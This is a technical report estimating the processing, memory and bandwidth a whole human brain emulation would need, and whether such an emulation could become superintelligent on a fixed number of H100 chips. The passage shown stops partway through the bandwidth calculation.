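# Whether an Emulated Mind Could Reach Superintelligence on the Computing Resources Available to It

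## The question and what is needed to judge it

A whole brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as the brain's owner would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have still debated the idea for decades, partly because an emulated mind could do things a biological mind cannot, such as copy itself or run at many times the original brain's speed.

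The question is whether a working emulation of one person could become superintelligent on computers with a fixed number of chips and a fixed amount of memory. An emulation of a good engineer, for example, would at first be about as clever as she was. It could become more capable only by running faster, copying itself or changing itself, and all of these require hardware. Much of the answer therefore comes from calculating whether the hardware is sufficient, but the calculations depend on assumptions about neuroscience that are much less certain than the arithmetic itself.

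### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap in distinguishing simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. That level is set by the finest biological process the program represents, which could be anything from the firing of whole neurons down to single molecules.

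Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or say that it doesn't remember. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

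The difference matters because the question assumes a mind that starts at human level. An emulation has all of the person's abilities, including ones that nobody thought to test, because it has the machinery that produced them. A simulation may lack some of them. The Stanford Digital Brain Project will produce a simulation by this definition, although its backers speak of a "digital twin". According to The Transmitter's *New Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human brain* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such a model could predict brain scans very well without representing any individual synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another.

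A model can also count as an emulation without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate, measurable property, and they count a model as "whole brain" once it includes 90% of the neurons. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), the physician Max Schons, who led the project behind their report, lists what he thinks any viable emulation must include, which is a wiring diagram, accurate neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and modulating systems such as hormones, and plasticity. No existing model has all of these.

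Without plasticity, the changes in synapses by which a brain learns, an emulation forms no lasting memories. It might hold a sensible conversation for a few minutes, but it could not learn a new trade, let alone work out how to improve itself. A "working" emulation therefore has to mean one with plasticity, which is a stronger assumption than it looks.

### What would count as superintelligence

Superintelligence, in the usual sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost all fields of thought. Beating everybody at chess falls short of it, and so does being the best physicist alive. Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separates three forms:

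- Speed superintelligence is a human-like mind running much faster. At 100 times human speed, the emulated engineer gets through a year's work in under four days.
- Collective superintelligence is a large number of minds working together so well that the group far outdoes any person or existing organization. Ten thousand copies of the engineer, each designing one part of a power station, would at least be a candidate.
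- Quality superintelligence is a mind that is better in kind. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to spare would still not prove a theorem, and a mind of this form would stand to the engineer roughly as she stands to the chimpanzee.

Hardware alone can buy speed and numbers. Quality takes a change to the mind itself, and nobody yet knows which change.

Not everyone would accept speed as a form of superintelligence. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a mind that only gets faster does not get more intelligent. He also defines a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. By his standard, running an emulated human mind faster would not make it superintelligent. Two people could agree on every number about an emulation's hardware and still disagree about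 whether it had become superintelligent, so any verdict has to specify which form of superintelligence it means.

### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the basic argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed humans in all such activities could design better machines than humans can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. (Good expected such a machine by 2000.)

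Good's argument was not specifically about brains. The economist Robin Hanson examined brain emulation in *If Uploads Come First*, an article in Extropy (1994). He compared emulating a brain to porting software, which a programmer who knows the program's language can do without understanding the program. Most of the article is about the consequences of speed and cheap copying, above all a population explosion of emulated workers. The analogy also suggests an obstacle to superintelligence, since a programmer who ports a program without understanding it has not learned how to improve it.

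Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap turned brain emulation into an engineering problem by setting out levels of detail and estimating the computing power each would require. Chalmers then stated the argument as premises: the brain is a machine, we will be able to emulate it, and the emulation will be a human-level artificial intelligence. He treats the further steps, to greater-than-human and then far-greater-than-human intelligence, as premises that need their own support. The first of those steps depends on whether the method that produced the machine can be extended.

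### Processing, memory and bandwidth

Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory. A computer running an emulation needs the speed to calculate what every neuron and synapse does next, and the memory to store their current states.

The measure for the first job is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. The second job takes memory capacity, measured in bytes. Only fast memory close to the processor is of much use, because disks, though large and cheap, are far too slow to read at every step. The working state is all the data that must be in fast memory while the emulation runs, mostly values for each synapse. A third measure, memory bandwidth, is the rate at which data can move between memory and processor.

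Processing is how fast a computer calculates, capacity is how much data it can hold in memory, and bandwidth is how fast it can move that data to the processor. Faster processing does not increase capacity.

A worked example shows how much this matters and will serve as the reference case from here on. The emulation has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, needs 6×10^17 FLOP/s to run at human speed, and has 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes) of working state. The neuron and synapse counts are anatomical estimates. The other two figures are assumptions within the ranges given in a 2026 LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*: 3×10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s and 3 to 5 petabytes. Published estimates of the processing required vary much more widely. The post was written with the help of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 and notes that the model wrote most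 of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. That is a reason to treat the figures as a starting point and redo the calculations.

The unit of hardware is the Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and, on the post's figure for this kind of work, manages 67 trillion FLOP/s. For the reference case the two requirements give very different bills:

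| Requirement | Amount | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing, at human speed | 6×10^17 FLOP/s | about 9,000 |
| Working state in fast memory | 3.5 petabytes | about 44,000 |

An owner with 9,000 chips would have all the processing the emulation needs but enough memory for only about a fifth of its state. Replacing them with chips that calculate ten times as fast but have the same memory would not reduce the memory shortfall. An owner with 44,000 chips could store the whole state and would in principle have nearly five times the necessary processing.

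The LessWrong post first estimates about 200,000 H100s, based on raw processing at a fairly detailed level of modelling. More efficient methods reduce the processing needed, so memory again becomes the limit, and the estimate falls to 10,000 to 40,000 chips. That range looks too low, because dividing the post's own figure of 3 to 5 petabytes by 80 gigabytes per chip gives 37,500 to 62,500 chips. Most of the post's range is feasible only if somebody finds a way to shrink the state. The reference case stays at 44,000 chips.

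The effect of a shortage depends on which resource is short. With half the processing power it needs and enough of everything else, an emulation runs at half speed. With too little memory, it has to keep part of its state in slower storage, and moving that data to the processor limits its speed. Even when the whole state fits in memory, low bandwidth can leave processors idle, and so can slow links between chips. Schons attributes the slowness of a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, which ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, mainly to chips waiting for one another's messages. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains.

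### How far off a human emulation is

Schons guesses that a first convincing mouse emulation will cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that a first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic, and says that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could arrive 20 to 50 years later. Both estimates depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's.

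The low estimate of tens of billions of dollars for the whole emulation presumably relies on equipment getting much cheaper, because elsewhere in the same essay Schons extrapolates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about a hundred billion at current equipment prices. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, pieced together from the data of many brains. Emulating one particular person, with her memories, is a further step, and he doesn't estimate when it will happen.

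Other forecasts are mostly later. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the estimate for *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) stood at November 2073, with 173 forecasters taking part and a displayed range of January 2042 to 2207. Forecasters on a companion question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), gave a 1% chance that emulation would be the first way to reach human-level digital intelligence. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the project as far outside the capabilities of the day; the explainer *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives his median date as 2064. The LessWrong post puts expert timelines at the mid-2040s at the earliest, but according to its summary, these timelines generally concern running a brain for a few seconds.

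These forecasts are not really independent. The post relies on Schons and his colleagues, and the field is small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The gap between the 2040s and the 2070s therefore doesn't mean much.

Advanced AI might shorten the wait, but sources disagree about how much. Schons doubts that it would help greatly, because the slow steps involve handling tissue and their pace is limited by chemistry. The LessWrong post is more optimistic, but still estimates that a superintelligent AI with billions to spend would need at least about a year to produce a human emulation from scratch.

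The main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary by the report's team, ranks this shortage above both hardware and algorithms. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* (2026) covers a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, who also argues that copying a living person's brain is limited by how completely scientists can measure it.

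Even models of the fruit fly's brain take only some of their inputs from measurement. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from a map of its connections?"), a 2026 article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines what such demonstrations take from measurement. In the best-known model of the fly's brain, only the pattern of connections and the number of contacts come from the map. The remaining inputs are either predicted by another model or set by the modellers to a single value for the whole brain.

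The emulated engineer is hypothetical and will probably remain so for decades. The H100 will be obsolete by the time anyone could scan her, so this report uses it only as a unit of computing power.

### The order of the judgement

The first question is how much processing and memory the emulation needs, and whether requiring it to be conscious increases that amount. These requirements and the hardware it has determine how fast it can run and in how many copies, which we need to know before we can judge whether it reaches speed or collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence depends on whether the emulation could find and make improvements to its own mind. The next question is whether it could get more hardware, since an emulation that starts with too little might earn the money for more or design it. The last question is how several emulations would share the same machines. They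 may be able to pool some of what each would otherwise need for itself, but they would compete for the rest.

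## How much processing an emulation needs

Researchers can only estimate how much processing a human emulation needs, because no such emulation exists to measure. They choose a level of detail, count the things the program has to track at that level, and multiply by the operations each one takes per second. If one update of a synapse takes 10 operations and the program updates each synapse 1,000 times a second, each synapse needs 10,000 FLOP/s, and 170 trillion synapses need 1.7×10^18 FLOP/s.

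Estimates of the processing an emulation needs depend on which components of the brain are counted and how often each needs updating. People disagree about both, and their choices can change the estimate by a factor of 10^15.

### The range across levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail. The table lists six of them to show how the processing needed increases. A spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends when it fires, and a compartment is a short stretch of a neuron that the program treats as having a single voltage.

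| Level of detail | Things tracked | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology (voltages, ion channels) | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome (adds small molecules such as neurotransmitters) | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
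| Proteome (adds proteins) | 10^19 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| Location of protein complexes in the cell | 10^21 states | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |

The processing required rises by fifteen powers of ten from top to bottom. Eight come from tracking more things. Four come from updating more often, since chemistry inside a cell changes much faster than the average activity of a large group of neurons. The other three come from doing more arithmetic at each update.

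An informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap asked what level of detail an emulation would need. According to AI Impacts (2015), participants found the levels requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s the most plausible, a range that spans a factor of ten million. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that the first emulations might have to model the brain down to protein complexes.

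Two of the totals are doubtful. For the spiking network, 10^15 synapses times 10 operations times 1,000 updates is 10^19, ten times the stated figure. The numbers in the electrophysiology row do multiply to the printed total of 10^22, but the roadmap elsewhere gives 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21. Sandberg and Bostrom called their figures order-of-magnitude estimates. They wanted to know roughly when computers would be large enough, and on the trends of the time a tenfold error moved that date by only about five years. The error matters more to an owner with a fixed number of chips, because an emulation might need 90,000 H100s instead of 9,000.

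### The 2025 report's two scenarios

The reference case starts from a more recent calculation by Zanichelli and colleagues, who consider two scenarios for running a human brain at normal speed, one simple and one moderately detailed. The figures below for the detailed scenario come from their report's data files, by way of the 2026 LessWrong post that supplied the reference case. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, lists the post's author as the LessWrong user djbinder. The ideas are djbinder's own, according to a note on the post, but Claude mostly wrote the appendices that contain the calculations, so each calculation is worth redoing.

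In the detailed scenario, every neuron has five compartments. The program computes their voltages with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how current flows as channels in the cell membrane open and close. The synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which each synapse has three changing quantities: the share of its transmitter supply that it releases per spike, the supply it has left, and the current it is passing to the next neuron. A synapse that has just transmitted several spikes in a row may therefore be weaker for the next few hundred milliseconds.

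The program updates everything 10,000 times a second. One update takes 345 operations for a neuron and 8 for a synapse, which gives:

- Neurons: 3.45×10^6 FLOP/s × 8.6×10^10 neurons = 3.0×10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 8×10^4 FLOP/s × 1.7×10^14 synapses = 1.36×10^19 FLOP/s

Together, the neurons and synapses need about 1.4×10^19 FLOP/s, or a little over 200,000 H100s. Synapses account for 98% of this because there are roughly 2,000 of them for every neuron, though each one needs only about 1/43 as much computation as a neuron. Simplifying the neurons alone could therefore save at most 2%.

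The simpler scenario uses integrate-and-fire neurons. Each has a single voltage that rises and falls with its inputs, and it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. djbinder estimates that a multi-compartment model needs roughly 100 times as much computation as a simple neuron with a few parameters per synapse. At that ratio, the simpler scenario would need something like 10^17 FLOP/s, and nearly all of the reduction would have to come from simpler synapses.

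Both scenarios omit long-term plasticity. The Tsodyks–Markram model does include changes in synaptic strength, but they fade within seconds, so an emulation built to either specification would form no lasting memories. The scenarios also leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the importance of both poorly understood. Neuromodulators would probably add little processing, because their concentrations vary slowly compared with a spike. The processing needed for glia is harder to estimate. A human brain has roughly as many glia as neurons, and if each one needed as much processing as a five-compartment neuron, they would add another 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

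### From 10^19 FLOP/s to the reference case

The reference case needs 6×10^17 FLOP/s, about 23 times less than the detailed scenario, even though it includes plasticity. djbinder reaches this figure by adding one processing requirement and removing two.

Adding plasticity doubles the load, although most forms of learning take little computation. One common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The program applies this rule only when a spike occurs, so at one spike a second and 100 operations per spike, it adds 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s, about a thousandth of the original load. Other rules make learning depend on the calcium level at each synapse, which changes continuously. Updating that level at every time step would roughly double the computation per synapse.

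The largest reduction in processing comes from event-driven simulation. The 2025 scenario is clock-driven, meaning it updates every synapse 10,000 times a second whether or not a spike has arrived. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second on average, so more than 99.9% of those updates are unnecessary. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and calculates all the change since the last spike in a single step. This loses no accuracy, because the synapse's three quantities follow simple curves between spikes. The current, for instance, decays as I(t) = I₀e^(−t/τ), where I₀ is the current just after the last spike and τ is a constant that sets how fast it fades. The program can compute the current half a second later with one formula, while the clock-driven version would take 5,000 steps.

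One such catch-up takes about 100 operations: three exponentials at about 25 operations each, and around 18 more to apply the spike and look up where it goes. No published source gives this total. At one spike a second, a synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and the total for all synapses falls 800-fold to 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s.

The emulation as a whole saves much less computation, because the neurons still need an update at every step. Those updates take 3×10^17 FLOP/s, which was 2% of the total in the clock-driven version and is now nearly all of it. At this firing rate, the total can fall by at most a factor of 44. In practice, djbinder allows for a reduction by a factor of 10 to 50 and uses 25 as the central value.

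Sandberg and Bostrom saw less advantage in event-driven simulation. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, each delivering one spike a second, receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. A clock-driven simulation updates the neuron just as often, so they concluded that the two methods are about equally fast. This doesn't really contradict djbinder. The clock-driven program they had in mind updates every neuron at each tick but handles a synapse only when a spike crosses it, which is most of what djbinder means by event-driven. The 25-fold saving comes mostly from the inefficiency of the 2025 baseline. The simulator NEST already handles synapses this way, with a Tsodyks–Markram synapse that performs the same sequence of operations.

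The last saving is lower precision. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doesn't reduce the number of operations, but an H100 can do about 130 trillion of them a second at half precision, against 67 trillion at full precision. The same work occupies half as many chips, so the load halves when measured in full-precision operations. Altogether:

1.39×10^19 × 2 ÷ 25 ÷ 2 = 5.6×10^17 FLOP/s, or roughly 6×10^17.

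The appendix converts this into about 5,000 H100s, but the correct number is about 9,000. The calculation counts the saving from lower precision twice, first by halving the load and then by dividing by the chip's half-precision speed. The top of djbinder's range is also too low. If event-driven simulation reduced the load only tenfold, the load would be 1.4×10^18 FLOP/s, but the post gives 10^18.

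A bigger worry is that the method applies the 25-fold saving to plasticity too. If calcium levels need regular updates, the program can't skip them between spikes. It is safer to add up the parts separately, tripling the cost of anything triggered by a spike, because graphics chips are slow at fetching data that is scattered around memory:

| Part of the load | FLOP/s at full precision |
|---|---|
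| Neurons, five compartments, updated at every step | 3.0×10^17 |
| Synapses, updated once per spike | 5×10^16 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 5×10^16 |
| Calcium at each synapse, 100 updates a second | 1.4×10^17 |
| Total | 5.4×10^17 |

The total is close to the reference figure even without using half precision, but it depends heavily on updating calcium 100 times a second. Calcium at a synapse rises in about a millisecond and then takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to decay, so 100 updates a second would capture most of the decay but miss the rise. If learning depends on the details of the rise, the program might need 1,000 updates a second, which would increase the total to 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s.

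Several of the steps are unproven at the necessary scale. The threefold penalty comes from tests on single chips. No published benchmark covers event-driven simulation across tens of thousands of chips, where many spikes must travel between machines. djbinder guesses that this communication could add a further factor of two to five. Half precision keeps only about three decimal digits, so adding 0.0001 to 1 gives 1. A synapse that learns through many tiny changes might never learn, so the program would have to store those values at full precision.

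The plasticity rules are the least certain part. They reproduce what synapses do under particular laboratory protocols, and nobody knows whether they hold for natural brain activity over days or weeks. The FLOP/s figure hardly reflects this uncertainty, because a wrong rule may require about as much computation as a right one.

The estimate does have some slack, because the 44,000 H100s that the reference case needs for memory can together perform 2.9×10^18 FLOP/s.

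### Carlsmith's lower estimate

A much lower figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, also appears in discussions of the brain's computing power. If it is correct, 15 H100s would be enough to run a mind, and the reference case would be too high by a factor of 600.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, arrived at this figure by asking a different question. He wanted to know how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

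- The mechanistic method estimates the cost of modelling the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. Carlsmith finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job software can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up its cost to the whole brain. He gives this less weight, partly because the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain.
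- The limit method uses energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3×10^−21 joules. The brain therefore can't erase more than about 7×10^21 bits a second. If each operation's worth of computing erases at least one bit, that is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s required.
- The communication method infers computing capacity from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly and hasn't vetted the estimates.

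Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21 FLOP/s. His median of about 10^15 is for one particular type of brain model. He acknowledges that these estimates are very uncertain, and suspects that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to low figures.

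Numbers this low can be derived from the reference case's synapse count. With 1.7×10^14 synapses, one spike a second and between 1 and 100 operations per spike, the load is between 1.7×10^14 and 1.7×10^16 FLOP/s, well inside Carlsmith's mechanistic range. This calculation no longer includes computing the voltage in five parts of every neuron 10,000 times a second.

Whether a detail of the brain can be left out depends on the goal. A program running at 10^15 FLOP/s might design power stations as well as an emulated engineer does, without remembering her childhood or sharing her preference between two equally good designs. Carlsmith's standard is task performance, which a program could meet without sharing any of her internal workings. His mechanistic method comes closest to emulation because it also starts from neurons and synapses, but it can drop any detail that doesn't affect task performance.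 Some of those details may distinguish her from another engineer of equal ability.

Carlsmith warns repeatedly that the right software may be very hard to create. An emulation avoids that problem by copying its software from a brain, but it also copies any inefficiency in how the brain works. His estimate is therefore relevant to how much computation an emulation might save by compressing itself into a smaller network, but not to how much it needs when it first runs.

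### Whether dendrites and molecules matter

The reference case could also be far too low if thought depends on biological detail that five compartments and a few numbers per synapse can't represent.

An emulation can leave out small-scale detail only where large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on it, a condition that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A programmer who emulates an old computer can ignore the currents inside its chips, because only the logical operations matter. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because small eddies end up changing the large ones. If the brain had no cut-off either, emulating it would be impossible at any practical level of detail.

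There is some evidence that small disturbances in the brain can have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite experiments in which stimulating a single neuron influenced a sensory decision. However, an emulation doesn't have to make the same choice as the original person at every moment, since that person might also choose differently on another day. Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion for emulating an individual is that the emulation's activity must resemble the original brain's more than any other brain's.

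Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, carry signals to the cell body, but parts of them can also produce their own spikes and sustained voltages. The neuron's response therefore depends on where its inputs arrive as well as how many there are. An integrate-and-fire model can't represent this, and a five-compartment model represents it crudely.

However, djbinder notes that simplified neuron models reproduce the spiking of real neurons in the cases where researchers can compare them with recordings. djbinder also points to patients who can still think and speak after losing large amounts of brain tissue. These patients are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that a brain can cope with missing neurons, whereas a poor neuron model would make similar errors in all 86 billion neurons at once.

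More compartments would quickly increase the processing needed, and event-driven simulation can't offset the increase, because each compartment needs an update at every step. In the 2025 scenario, a compartment takes 69 operations per update. If that number stays the same, about 45 compartments per neuron would use all the processing capacity of the 44,000 H100s. Sandberg and Bostrom assume about 10,000 per neuron for their electrophysiology level.

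The main argument for simulating molecules is that learning depends on them. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation. Lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation through processes that involve making proteins. Changing a single amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects cognitive style. John Fiala, who took part in the workshop behind the roadmap, thought an emulation would probably need to work at the metabolome level or finer to capture everything that ion channels, proteins and chemical messengers contribute.

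These findings show that learning depends on chemistry, but a running emulation may not need to track that chemistry. To represent a drug that makes a synapse respond half as strongly, a program may only need to halve one number. Many of the molecular processes behind learning are also slow. The roadmap's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s assumes that the program updates every concentration 10,000 times a second. Updating them once a second would take 10^21 FLOP/s, which is still about 15 million H100s.

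Researchers may need molecular simulations only to discover the rules of learning, and could then run the emulation using just those rules. Even those simulations would take a lot of computing with current methods. djbinder describes a 2025 simulation of one signalling pathway in a single dendritic spine, the bump on a dendrite where a synapse sits. Simulating ten seconds of biological time took about ten days on one supercomputer node.

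Zanichelli and colleagues think that only experiments can settle which details matter. They propose starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same animals. Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested using such data to build the most detailed model possible, then simplifying it step by step to see when its behaviour starts to change. Nobody has done this for a whole brain yet. The table shows how much a wrong guess would change the full-precision total of 5.4×10^17 FLOP/s, varying one assumption at a time.

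| Version of the emulation | FLOP/s | H100s for processing at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Five compartments, calcium updated 100 times a second | 5.4×10^17 | 8,000 |
| Calcium updated 1,000 times a second | 1.8×10^18 | 26,000 |
| 100 compartments per neuron | 6.2×10^18 | 92,000 |
| Calcium updated 10,000 times a second | 1.4×10^19 | 209,000 |
| 10,000 compartments per neuron | 5.9×10^20 | 9 million |

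The first two versions would run at human speed on the 44,000 H100s that the reference case needs for its memory. With 100 compartments per neuron, the emulated engineer would think at about half her normal speed, and with 10,000 compartments, one day of her life would take more than six months to simulate.

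## How much memory it needs, and how fast the memory must be

The reference case needs about 9,000 H100s for processing and 44,000 for memory, so memory determines the size of the machine. The memory required is the number of synapses multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. This figure is easily confused with two others, because "the data in a brain" can mean the raw scan, the stored description or the working state.

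The raw scan needs by far the most storage. It consists of the images from which researchers would trace the wiring, usually at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains about 10^21 cubes 10 nanometres across, so at one byte per cube the scan takes up 10^21 bytes, or a million petabytes. Using 20-nanometre cubes would reduce that to an eighth. The emulation never reads these images while it runs, so they can stay on disk or tape. They are worth keeping because scanning destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't rescan it for anything the first analysis missed.

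The stored description is the list of neurons and synapses that software extracts from the images. At 100 bits per synapse, it takes up 1.7×10^16 bits, or about 2 petabytes. Most of those bits identify the two neurons that each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits, so identifying both takes 74, which leaves 26 bits for everything else about the synapse.

The working state also includes values that change from moment to moment, and only the working state has to be in fast memory.

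### Deriving the 3.5 petabytes

The calculation behind the reference case starts with 16 bytes per synapse, which is enough for four 32-bit numbers. Three are the changing quantities of the Tsodyks–Markram model, one of which is the synapse's current, and the fourth is an address. This gives:

16 bytes × 1.7×10^14 synapses = 2.7×10^15 bytes, or 2.7 petabytes

These four numbers don't include the synapse's lasting strength, which probably holds much of what a person remembers. A program could make room for it by adding together currents that fade at the same rate, and storing one running total for each part of a neuron instead of a separate current for every synapse.

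Plasticity roughly doubles the 16 bytes per synapse, because the program also has to store traces of recent spikes, the calcium level, and a record of whether a recent change is becoming permanent. Storing values in 16 bits instead of 32 shrinks the original 16 bytes only to 10, because the addresses stay the same size. If the plasticity values shrink in the same proportion, a synapse takes about 20 bytes and the total is about 3.5 petabytes.

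That last step is doubtful, because the plasticity values may need full precision, which would raise the total to 4.4 petabytes.

| Version | Bytes per synapse | Working state | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term plasticity, full precision | 16 | 2.7 PB | 34,000 |
| Plasticity, full precision | 32 | 5.4 PB | 68,000 |
| Plasticity at full precision, the rest at lower precision | 26 | 4.4 PB | 55,000 |
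| Lower precision throughout (reference case) | about 20 | 3.5 PB | 44,000 |

Neurons add little to the total memory. A neuron with five compartments, each storing four 32-bit values, takes 80 bytes, so all 86 billion neurons need about 7 terabytes, or 0.2% of the reference figure. Giving every neuron 100 compartments would multiply the processing by more than ten but add only 4% to the memory.

The addresses could take more memory than the table allows for. A 32-bit number can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, so each chip must number its own neurons separately. Each chip holds about 2 million neurons, so 32 bits are enough for that. But when a spike arrives from another chip, the program has to look up which synapses it belongs to. If each neuron's 2,000 or so outgoing synapses were scattered at random over 44,000 chips, nearly every synapse would need its own entry in the lookup table,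 adding about 5 bytes per synapse, or 0.85 petabytes in total. Much of the brain's wiring is local, so the lookup table should be smaller if neighbouring neurons share a chip.

### Whether the state could be smaller

The reference case uses about 165 bits per synapse, far more than a real synapse seems to store. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a small piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, and looked for axons that made two synapses on the same dendrite. Two such synapses should have had the same history of activity, so any difference between them indicates how precisely the brain sets a synapse's size. The pairs were nearly identical. From this the team calculated that synapses come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or about 4.7 bits of information, since 2^4.7 is about 26.

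At 4.7 bits each, the strengths of all 170 trillion synapses would take up 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s, but strength is just one of the values the program needs. Storing it in 5 bits instead of 16 would save only 11 of the 165 bits per synapse, and the addresses and fast-changing values would still have to be stored. The program would also need somewhere to accumulate changes too small to move a synapse from one of the 26 sizes to the next. The 4.7-bit figure comes from a small sample in one region of a rat's brain, and it infers strength from size.

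A psychological estimate is much lower. Thomas Landauer (a psychologist, not the physicist behind the energy limit on computing) estimated in 1986 that people take in about 2 bits a second while conscious. Over a lifetime this comes to 1.5×10^9 bits, or about 10^9 after subtracting what they forget. That is 125 megabytes, so one H100 could hold the memories of 640 people.

Landauer estimated how much information people remember, not the size of the machinery that remembers it. A letter may take up 100 kilobytes, but the computer needs gigabytes to run the program that edits it. The engineer's brain also has to see, speak and reason. Her memories are presumably spread over vast numbers of synapses that do other work too, and nobody knows how to separate them out. A program that stored her memories in 125 megabytes and used different machinery to think with them might be useful, but it would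 be a simulation of her rather than an emulation.

Pruning is a more promising way to save memory. Synapses vary greatly in strength, and many are weak, so a program might leave out the weakest 50% to 90% and need only a half to a tenth of the memory. Removing half would bring the reference case down to 22,000 H100s. Removing 80% would bring it to just under 9,000, about the number it needs for processing, so further pruning would save few chips at human speed.

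*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that pruning can remove up to 80% of an artificial neural network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, though pruning further often ruins accuracy. But staying accurate on a task is a much easier standard to meet than remaining the same person. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, so removing many weak ones could change when it fires, and learning might later have strengthened some of the synapses removed. Nobody has validated pruning on a detailed brain model, so the reference case keeps every synapse.

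Programmers can also save memory by recalculating values instead of storing them. Gholami and colleagues note that this can cut memory use in training neural networks up to fivefold, with 20% more computation. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors by regenerating the connections whenever the program needed them. One simulated second took 50 days. He could do this because the wiring was random. The engineer's wiring depends on her genes and everything that has happened to her, so no short formula would regenerate it.

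### How fast the memory must be

Bandwidth depends heavily on how the program handles synapses that are doing nothing. A clock-driven program reads every synapse 10,000 times a second:

16 bytes × 1.7×10^14 × 10,000 = 2.7×10^19 bytes a second, or 27 exabytes (27,000 petabytes)

That doesn't include writing the results back. An H100 can move about 3 terabytes a second between memory and processor, so reading alone would take 9 million chips.

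An event-driven program reads and rewrites a synapse only when a spike reaches it, moving about 64 bytes each time. At one spike a second:

64 bytes × 1.7×10^14 × 1 = 1.1×10^16 bytes a second, or 11 petabytes

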